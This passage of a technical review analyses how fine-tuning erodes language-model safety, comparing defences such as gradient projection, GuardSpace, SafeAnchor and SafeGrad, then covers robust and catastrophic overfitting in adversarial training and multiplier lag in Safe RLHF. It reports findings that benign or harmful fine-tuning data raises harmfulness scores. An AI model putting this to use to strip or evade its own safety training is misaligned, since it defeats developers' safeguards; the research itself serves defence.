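| $y=0$ | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| $y=x^2/2$ | 0.137 | 0.032 | 0 |
| $y=-x^2/2$ | 0.00005 | 0.032 | 0 |

In the last row, the weights happen to drift along the safe curve, so a fixed projection does worse than no projection. That row is also a counterexample to the fourth-power law, because it meets all three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition, yet without projection the safety loss grows only as $t^8$ rather than $t^4$.

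The published proof does not cover this case because it leaves an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. An appendix allows the sensitive subspace to rotate, but requires the curvature coupling to outweigh the rotation. The main text treats this as a minor correction. The law is therefore better read as a description of what can happen than as a proof that losing safety is inevitable.

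### A perfect start, gradient flow and short times

The theory assumes that the original model gives exactly the ideal distribution of responses, so no small change could make it safer. Real models fall short of this, so their safety can rise or fall in direct proportion to $t$, and this linear effect outweighs a fourth-power effect early on. Another appendix makes the weaker assumption that the safety loss has a lower limit for every small change of the weights, but this also fails if some small change would improve safety.

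Gradient flow also leaves out the optimizer. With AdamW's rescaling, $y$ in the two-weight example soon moves about as fast as $x$, even though the gradient for $y$ is much smaller. Without gradient noise, $y$ would reach about −0.2 or lower at an accumulated learning rate of 0.2, and the safety loss would be at least 0.2 instead of 0.002. The safety loss would then grow roughly as the square of $t$. Gradient noise weakens the effect because it increases the number that AdamW divides by.

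AdamW rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, which can undo a projection. A gradient of $(1,-2)$ is orthogonal to the sensitive direction $(2,1)$, but AdamW's first step turns it into a move along $(1,-1)$, which is not orthogonal to that direction. Guo and colleagues describe projecting the gradient and train with AdamW, so their updates may still move the weights along sensitive directions. Projecting the finished update, including weight decay, would prevent this. GuardSpace avoids the problem because its projector is part of the layer.

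The law also holds only early in fine-tuning, while the $t^4$ term dominates. Nobody has worked out how long that period lasts for a real model, and a typical fine-tune could run well past it.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, most of which had 100 examples. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests, and an AI judge scored the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5.

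| Fine-tuning data | LoRA, Qwen | LoRA, LLaMA | All weights, Qwen | All weights, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Random general instructions | 2.68 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| Maths problems | 3.63 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Instructions selected for harmful effect | 3.15 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
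| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful responses | 4.55 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on harmless maths problems greatly weakened Qwen's safety but barely affected LLaMA's. LLaMA's harmfulness did not change after LoRA training on summaries or maths, which contradicts the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

The experiments tested two parts of the theory, one of which was low-rank sensitivity. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. Some of this concentration comes from the small sample, because if each response contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. How fast those 100 fall is more informative, but showing that the pattern is specific to safety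 would require a comparison with text unrelated to safety.

The other test used an *overlap score*. If $u$ is the compressed change in a weight matrix after fine-tuning, the score is

$$u^{\top}Fu,$$

which is twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts. When all weights were trained, harmful datasets and most of the deceptively harmless ones had higher scores than the benign datasets. The exception was the set of instructions selected for harmful effect, which raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70 without a clearly higher overlap score. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA changes the model's dominant directions, so a Fisher matrix from the original model becomes less reliable.

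The overlap score also depends on both the direction and the size of the weight change. Doubling the change without altering its direction quadruples the score, so a high score may mean only that the dataset changed the weights a lot. Calculating the score requires the fine-tuned weights, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk using only the dataset and the Fisher matrix. A team that has those weights could also run the 520 prompts.

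Nobody measured the fourth-power law itself, because the experiments recorded harmfulness only at the end of each run, not as the accumulated learning rate grew. A direct test would be to save the model at several points, measure the KL divergence on safety prompts, and check whether it grows 16-fold each time $t$ doubles.

The curvature coupling $\gamma$ wasn't measured either. Springer and colleagues say the second derivatives take too much computation to calculate, which is true of the full matrix $\nabla g$. But the condition needs only the product $\nabla g\,g$. A team could approximate this product with two gradient calculations, by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, computing the gradient again and dividing the change in the gradient by the size of the move.

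### Does safety have its own directions?

All these defences assume that a team can protect safety without blocking useful learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then removed those directions from later fine-tuning updates. The fine-tuning data was 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy, and removing these directions was no better than removing random ones at reducing harmfulness while preserving maths accuracy.

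Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates and found the strongest overlap between harmful and useful fine-tuning. If safety had its own subspace, the strongest overlap should be between harmful fine-tuning and the original alignment training, since they change safety in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in the shared directions.

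This doesn't rule out GuardSpace, which protects the inputs that harmful prompts produce and doesn't need safety to occupy its own part of weight space. It needs only enough directions outside those inputs to learn the new task. These may be few, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts share many of their main activation directions. GuardSpace's tests covered sentiment, news topics and school maths, which a model might not need many directions to learn.

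Developers of these defences also disagree about which directions to protect. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes Safe LoRA as projecting updates onto a safety subspace, defined by the difference between the aligned and unaligned models. *AsFT* (2025) penalizes movement away from a similar direction. Both methods keep updates along directions associated with alignment, whereas SafeAnchor keeps updates out of the directions it identifies as safety-critical. Both approaches can make sense if the safe region is a narrow valley, where safety changes little along the valley and sharply across it.

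Results from one test setting don't always carry over to another. In GuardSpace's comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, AsFT was the second-best defence, with 8.1% harmful responses on average. When Seth and colleagues tested many methods under one protocol with other models, AsFT barely did better than no defence. SafeGrad, which removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with a gradient from safety data, did well, for example raising the refusal rate from 52% to 94% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on legal text. These were single runs, so small differences between the leading methods mean little.

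### Learning rate and batch size

Careful optimizer settings may prevent much of the damage without any projection. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. Tuning the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update reduced unsafe responses from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the model's score on a general test of instruction following from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. They used no weight decay, so it can't explain the damage.

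Tuning the training settings also reduced unsafe responses in other models, but less completely. The rate fell from 63% to 13% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49% to 18% for a Phi model of similar size. The choice of data also mattered. Fine-tuning Llama on Orca, another instruction dataset, produced almost no unsafe responses even before the settings were tuned.

These results fit the idea that damage grows with the accumulated learning rate. A larger batch means fewer updates per pass through the data, so the accumulated learning rate is smaller if the learning rate stays the same. Kim and colleagues also found that models whose weights had moved further tended to give more unsafe responses. In some runs they added passes to make up for slower learning, and safety still improved. This suggests that noise matters too, because small batches and large steps add random movement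 that gradient flow does not include. A team could separate the two explanations by changing the batch size while keeping the accumulated learning rate fixed.

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also reports that harmfulness rises with the learning rate, then levels off at a high value once the rate exceeds 0.00005. At those rates, models may have lost most of their safety early in the run, and an early-time law no longer applies.

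Kim and colleagues got the unsafe share on Dolly down to 2.7% by averaging weights during training:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta .$$

They attribute this to knowledge kept from the original model. But with their best setting of $\alpha=0.25$, the original model's direct share of the average falls below one in a million after ten updates, so the formula as published doesn't explain why the method works so well.

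### Re-estimating the directions during training

Updating the projection during a run would deal with safety-critical directions that turn. In the example where safety is perfect along $y=x^2/2$, suppose the program estimates the sensitive direction $n$ times, at equal intervals of $x$ from the start. The safety loss is then

$$\frac{1.25\,x^4}{n^2}.$$

Making four estimates instead of one reduces it 16-fold. If the learning rate falls, equal amounts of movement take different numbers of steps. With linear decay to zero, estimates at equal intervals of accumulated learning rate would come at the start and after about 13%, 29% and 50% of the steps.

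Guo and colleagues re-estimate the safety-critical directions only between fine-tuning stages. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code. After each subject, they computed a new Fisher matrix from 500 safety examples and merged the new directions with the old. On a combined measure of refusal, truthfulness and bias, the model scored 91.4 before fine-tuning, 43.6 after ordinary LoRA training and 85.2 with their method, SafeAnchor. Performance on the three subjects was only 1.3 points lower than with ordinary training. SafeAnchor also adds a KL penalty on safety prompts and retrains on safety data if refusals fall too far, so the result can't be credited to re-estimation alone.

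Each estimate took about 12.4 minutes on two A100 processors, and the projection made every training step about 18% slower. Ten estimates per subject would lengthen the whole run from under 8 hours to about 13. Estimating at every step would take about eight days per subject, assuming 16 examples per update. SafeGrad needs less compute if it recomputes its safety gradient at every step, since this adds roughly one gradient calculation per step. However, it protects only one direction at a time, and its safety gradient is close to zero until safety begins to decline.

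Re-estimation doesn't repair earlier damage. Each new projection protects the model's current state, and removes movement back towards safety as well as movement away from it. Guo and colleagues exempt their KL penalty from the projection for this reason. But the penalty's reference is the model from the end of the previous subject, so it doesn't pull the model all the way back to the original. Their refusal test compares each stage with the original model, so it can detect a decline that builds up over several subjects.

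*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning. It reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape on harmful content, which suggests that safe behaviour has been displaced rather than erased. The method uses second derivatives to raise the loss on harmful responses while preserving performance on the new task.

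## Adversarial training after the learning rate drops

Projection defences can fail because the directions they protect go out of date. Adversarial training avoids this by searching for the model's weak points again at every step, but this works only if each search finds an input close to the worst one. Image classifiers can lose their robustness partway through such training even while the training loss looks normal. This happens either because the search fails or because the robustness stops carrying over to new images. The second failure usually occurs soon after the learning rate drops.

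### The worst-case loss and Danskin's theorem

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train a classifier to minimize the worst-case loss

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $\mathcal S$ the set of allowed changes. Usually no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

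Each update has two parts. An *inner search* looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The second part treats $\delta$ as a constant, although the worst change depends on the weights. *Danskin's theorem* justifies this shortcut. If a single change $\delta^*$ is the worst and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

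$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

A tiny step in the weights may shift the worst input slightly, but the loss is already at its maximum there, so the shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. Madry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, and that the search for the worst input finds local peaks in the loss rather than the true maximum. They argue that the kinks are too rare to matter and that training on a local peak still lowers the loss for that attack. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading if the search ends far from the worst input, and that people generally stop the search early.

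Ties cause another problem, which Latorre and colleagues pointed out in work that *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarizes. Suppose two changes tie for the highest loss, and their losses have gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ with respect to two weights. A small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5 times the learning rate but raises the second by the learning rate, so the worst-case loss goes up. A small step against the average of the two gradients would lower both losses.

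The standard search is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step, $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, and requires much less computation.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that long adversarial training makes classifiers less robust on new images, an effect they call *robust overfitting*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images. By the end of training it misclassified 51.4%,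 even though its error on attacked training images had kept falling.

The table shows test errors at the most robust checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Error under attack, best → final | Error on unchanged images, same checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
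| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, ordinary test accuracy improved slightly while robustness declined, so a team that watched only the training loss and ordinary accuracy would have missed the decline. The ImageNet result comes from training a published model further, and its final error varied widely between epochs.

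This is a failure of generalization, which Danskin's condition does not explain. The network resists attacks on the images it trained on but not on new ones, where the kind of attack used in training still finds damaging changes.

The accumulated learning rate would have been a poor guide to the decline. The whole decline happens in the second half of the CIFAR-10 run, which contributes only about 5% of the accumulated learning rate.

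Rice and colleagues also tried gentler schedules on CIFAR-10: nine small drops over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine decline, and a cycle that rises to a peak and returns to zero. Robust overfitting still occurred, and the best checkpoint was always worse than with the sudden drop. A larger first drop improved the best checkpoint. On a smaller network, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.006 gave a best error of 46.0%, compared with 49.3% for a drop to 0.05.

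Their remedy was early stopping. They set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them regularly during training and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error on them. This gave a test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best checkpoint in hindsight. Regularizers did worse when training ran to the end. The best setting of weight decay gave an error of 55.2%, and *cutout*, which hides part of each training image, gave 48.8%. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. A newer method, TRADES, had reported an error of 43.4% from an early checkpoint, and plain PGD training with early stopping matched it.

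### Is the drop in the learning rate the cause?

A controlled experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, suggests that lowering the learning rate causes robust overfitting, at least on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting did not appear by the end of training when they kept the rate constant, but it began immediately when they lowered the rate at any of several epochs. Larger drops made it worse.

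They explain this with *non-robust features*, faint patterns that help to predict a class but that an attacker can easily alter. Suppose an attacker adds a faint dog pattern to a training photo of a cat. At a high learning rate, the network can't memorize such details and keeps getting many of these images wrong. At a low rate, it learns to answer "cat", and so learns to treat the dog pattern as a sign of a cat. An attacker can then strengthen the faint dog pattern already present in a new photo of a dog to get the answer "cat".

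Two measurements support this account. Wang and colleagues saved attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested the network on them again from epoch 150 onward. It classified fewer than 25% of them correctly if the learning rate had stayed constant, but most of them correctly if the rate had dropped. After a drop, if the network had often mistaken class A for class B during training, it also tended to mistake B for A on test images. Without a drop, there was almost no such correlation.

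The drop may matter less than the low rate that follows. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01, and robustness began to decline before any drop. Keeping the rate high throughout isn't an attractive fix, because it loses the improvement that comes right after a drop.

Wang and colleagues instead lower the learning rate by a smaller factor and penalize the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of a running average of its weights. Under ordinary training, accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, fell from 47.5% at the best checkpoint to 42.3% at the end. With their method, it was 51.1% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end. With weight averaging alone, it still fell from 49.9% to 43.8%.

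Recent work confirms the pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is mild when pixels may change by only 2/255 and more severe at larger limits. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test images that lose their robustness between the best and last checkpoints. The network still classifies the unchanged versions of these images correctly, which suggests that it has kept the useful features but lost its margin against attack.

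In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Muon reached good robustness sooner than AdamW, but several runs still lost robustness late in training. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on attacked validation images. Changing the training objective may help more than changing the optimizer, since *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a reformulated version of adversarial training whose last and best checkpoints perform similarly.

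### Catastrophic overfitting

Madry and colleagues had already found that single-step training could fail completely against a multi-step attack. Their larger network, trained with FGSM, correctly classified 90.3% of unchanged test images and 95.1% of those attacked with FGSM, but none of those attacked with PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that such training often works at first and then collapses within an epoch or two, a failure they call *catastrophic overfitting*. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, all with a limit of 8/255.

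| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0% |
| 7-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The random start made single-step training usable, and a run took 12 minutes instead of 69 for PGD. But when Rice and colleagues trained to convergence under the schedule with sudden drops, the step of 10/255 eventually led to collapse, and they had to reduce it to 7/255. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that the random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller. With a limit of 10/255, training with a random start also ended at 0%.

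The collapse happens because FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation. If the loss is linear in the pixels throughout the allowed range, a single full step along the sign of the gradient reaches the worst input exactly. If the loss curves, the step can miss. Suppose the loss along one pixel is

$$L(\delta)=1+\sin(\pi\delta/\epsilon).$$

The loss is 1 at the original image and slopes upwards, so FGSM moves to $\delta=\epsilon$, where the loss is again 1. The worst change is $\delta=\epsilon/2$, where the loss peaks at 2. The weight update then uses the gradient at a harmless input, so Danskin's theorem no longer applies and nothing in training lowers the peak. Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real networks, where the changes that PGD found after a collapse tended to lie inside the allowed range instead of at its edges.

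Training can produce this curvature because the curvature lowers the FGSM loss, just as real robustness would. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the result to a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern. A single-step attack produces a narrow range of changes to the input, and the network learns to recognize them. In the paper's tests, a penalty on the squared size of the weights did not prevent the late loss of robustness.

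### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion detect the curvature by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. Their measure, *gradient alignment*, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where each component of $\eta$ is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that range. In the sine example it is 0, because the slope is positive for half of the range and negative for the other half.

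In one CIFAR-10 run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

They also reproduced the failure in a network with one layer and four filters, where a single filter caused it. That filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the failure to individual filters in deep networks.

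Adding a penalty for low alignment, which they call GradAlign, prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even over 200 epochs, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Runs longer than 30 epochs still became slightly less robust on test images, so robust overfitting is a separate problem. The two failures show up in different tests:

| Test | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
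|---|---|---|
| Training attack on training images | Looks normal | Looks excellent |
| Stronger attack on training images | Looks normal | Fails |
| Training attack on new images | Fails | Looks excellent |
| Stronger attack on new images | Fails | Fails |

Catastrophic overfitting comes mainly from using an attack that takes little compute, since ten-step PGD avoided it in the same setting. The schedule and run length affect whether and when it happens.

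### The collapse batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved FGSM-trained networks every 25 to 100 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Over the 200 to 300 batches before it, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack gradually fell from 0.79 to 0.32, a warning that checks once per epoch would miss.

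Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The averaged network scored no better than chance until Pan recomputed its batch normalization averages, which the optimizer doesn't control.

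This suggested repairing the model by resetting its weights to their average when accuracy on attacked validation images falls 8 points below its best. Pan tested the resets on a stronger single-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs without them. With resets, none of the four runs ended in collapse, and their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. The timing of the reset was critical in one run, where raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed it by an epoch and lowered the final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%.

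Four successes are weak evidence, as Pan acknowledges, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. Resets also did little to help plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

The strength of the validation attack also matters. After one collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack broke the network. In another collapsed run, accuracy stayed at 59% under the ten-step validation attack but was only 26% under a 50-step attack on test images. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation images. But the network never trained on those images, so the difference in attack strength may be a better explanation. Running the 50-step attack on the validation images would show which explanation is right.

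### Language models

No published study appears to have measured either effect in adversarial training of language models, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from vision-language models. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) tests a method that adversarially trains only a model's prompt. A gap in robust loss opened between the classes used in training and new ones, at every learning rate from 0.001 to 0.004 and for runs of 50 to 200 epochs. The gap resembles robust overfitting but doesn't depend on one particular learning rate.

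Danskin's argument and its failure could both carry over to language models. Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, build on methods that search for harmful changes to *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Embeddings vary continuously, so the search can follow gradients as it does with pixels. Their method gives more weight to the adversarial examples with the highest loss. This substantially reduced the success of attacks, but reweighting can't help with attacks that the search doesn't find.

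Adversarial training may also miss the weakness that Bach and colleagues found beyond the first few tokens of a response. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests. The training signal then shrinks even though the weakness remains, much as happens after an FGSM collapse.

A team could look for both effects by saving checkpoints before and after the learning rate drops, then attacking each one with the search used in training and with a much stronger search. It would run both searches on training prompts and new prompts, and include attacks that force the response to begin with harmful text.

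## A safety constraint whose multiplier must keep pace with the model

Like adversarial training, constrained safety training combines two processes, and one can fall behind the other. The first trains the model to be helpful, and the second adjusts the multiplier on a penalty for harm. If the multiplier can't rise far enough before the run ends, the finished model still exceeds the limit on harm.

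### The two updates in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two scoring models on separate human judgements. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Let $J_R$ be the average reward and $J_C$ the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Training then looks for

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big].$$

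The expression in brackets is the *Lagrangian*, and $\lambda$ is now the multiplier, not the weight decay coefficient. The minimization raises $\lambda$ while $J_C$ is positive and lowers it while $J_C$ is negative, similar to how early RLHF programs adjusted their KL coefficients.

Apart from a term that retrains the model on ordinary instructions, the two updates are

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{\eta_k}{1+\lambda_k}\nabla\big(J_R-\lambda_kJ_C\big),\qquad \ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha_k\lambda_kJ_C(\theta_k),$$

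where $\eta_k$ is the policy's learning rate and $\alpha_k$ the multiplier's. Dividing by $1+\lambda_k$ keeps the policy's steps from growing with the multiplier. The program estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs. Many other methods use a simpler rule for the multiplier,

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha_kJ_C(\theta_k)\big).$$

In the logarithmic version, the multiplier rises by about $\alpha_k\lambda_k^2J_C$ per step, so it rises a quarter as fast when its value is 0.5 as when it is 1. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same version for models that also take images as input.

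The constraint limits only the average cost across responses. Dai and colleagues first wrote a limit for every response, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter version. One response with a cost of 9 and three with a cost of −3 average to zero, so a model could meet a limit of zero while a quarter of its responses were very harmful. Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3 in their second and third rounds of training.

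After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%. New adversarial prompts were also added between rounds, so the drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

### What the convergence proofs require

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that a method with the simpler multiplier rule converges if the learning rates satisfy

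$$\sum_k\alpha_k=\sum_k\eta_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k(\alpha_k^2+\eta_k^2)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\alpha_k}{\eta_k}\to 0 .$$

Because the sums are infinite, there is no fixed limit on how far either process can move. If the multiplier's learning rates added up to only 5, a constant violation of 0.1 could raise the multiplier by at most 0.5, however long the run.

Each update uses a noisy estimate of the violation, and the finite sum of squared learning rates controls this noise. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, those after step $n$ add variance $\sigma^2\sum_{k>n}\alpha_k^2$ to the multiplier. This added variance shrinks to zero as $n$ grows only if $\sum_k\alpha_k^2$ is finite. With a constant learning rate, the sum is infinite and the multiplier keeps fluctuating.

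The last condition makes the multiplier change more slowly than the policy. The policy then has time to adapt to the current multiplier, so the measured violation reflects that multiplier rather than an earlier one. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a slow multiplier as capturing the overall trend in whether the policy can satisfy the constraint.

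A cosine schedule that takes both rates to zero meets only the condition on squares. The rates must also have infinite sums, but theirs are finite because the run ends. If both rates follow the same curve from different peaks, the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's stays constant, when the proof requires it to approach zero. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the policy's rate followed a cosine schedule, while Dai and colleagues list a single value of 0.01 for the multiplier's rate and no schedule. If that rate was constant, the ratio grew during the round. Late in such a run, the multiplier can still rise, but the policy can hardly respond because its own rate is close to zero.

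The rates $\eta_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\alpha_k=1/k$ meet all three conditions. But the multiplier's rates, $\alpha_k$, add up to only 7.5 after 1,000 steps, and their sum takes about 270 million steps to reach 20. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't guarantee a good result in a run of practical length.

The theorem also guarantees only that training converges to some point. To conclude that this point satisfies the safety constraint, Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of the constrained cost satisfies it and that the multiplier has no cap. With a cap, the penalty may be too weak however long training lasts.

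### A multiplier that runs out of learning rate

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the multiplier's learning rate falls from 0.01 to zero along a cosine, so that its mean is 0.005. If the harm rate stays 0.1 above the limit, the simpler rule raises the multiplier by

$$1{,}000\times 0.005\times 0.1=0.5 .$$

If the multiplier starts at zero and must reach 2 to bring harm down to the limit, the run ends with harm still above it. The multiplier looks settled by then because it rises by only about 0.0008 in the last 100 steps. If the policy's learning rate follows the same schedule, its weights also stop moving. The harm estimate still shows the violation, but a team that judges convergence by whether the training curves are flat could miss it.

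In practice, harm should fall as the multiplier rises, which slows the multiplier's growth further. The table assumes that the violation falls linearly from 0.1 to 0 as the multiplier rises from 0 to 2, and that the policy responds immediately.

| Multiplier's learning rate over 1,000 steps | Accumulated learning rate | Final multiplier | Final violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, 0.01 to zero | 5 | 0.44 | 0.078 |
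| Constant, 0.01 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.061 |
| Cosine, 0.04 to zero | 20 | 1.26 | 0.037 |
| Constant, 0.04 | 40 | 1.73 | 0.014 |
| Cosine, 0.1 to zero | 50 | 1.84 | 0.008 |

The schedule is only part of the cause. The peak rate is also too low for a run this short, since even a constant rate of 0.01 leaves most of the violation in place. With the first schedule, reducing the violation to 0.01 would take about 9,200 steps.

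The starting value matters more under the logarithmic rule. With a constant violation of 0.1 and an accumulated rate of 5, a multiplier that starts at 1 doubles to 2, while one that starts at 0.5 reaches only 0.67. Dai and colleagues started the multiplier at 1, 0.5 and 1 in their three rounds.

### Oscillation and lag

A faster multiplier can cause the opposite problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the standard update acts as *integral control*, because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising until harm reaches the limit, even if harm is already falling quickly. By then the multiplier is often too high, so harm drops well below the limit. The multiplier then slowly comes down, and harm rises again.

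Their remedy adds two terms, one for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. This reduced oscillation in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) argues that such controllers need retuning for each environment and proposes one that adapts automatically. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) reports that momentum, which helps in ordinary training, fails for multipliers.

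Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard theory often guarantees convergence only for the average of all versions from the run, but developers release the last version. They give the example of maximizing $xy$ over $x$ while minimizing it over $y$. The solution is $x=y=0$, but with a learning rate of $\alpha$ for both variables, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. At a rate of 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

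Decaying the learning rate from 0.1 to zero on a cosine schedule still leaves the pair $(x,y)$ about 6.5 times as far from the solution as it started. The circling stops because the steps shrink to zero, so the final point depends on when that happens.

A KL penalty can damp the oscillation if the multiplier moves slowly enough. Li and colleagues tested a toy model with two possible responses, a 30% limit on one of them, $\beta=0.05$ and learning rates of 0.6, and the standard method never converged. A linear approximation of the same problem suggests that simultaneous updates would converge if the multiplier's rate were below about 0.24.

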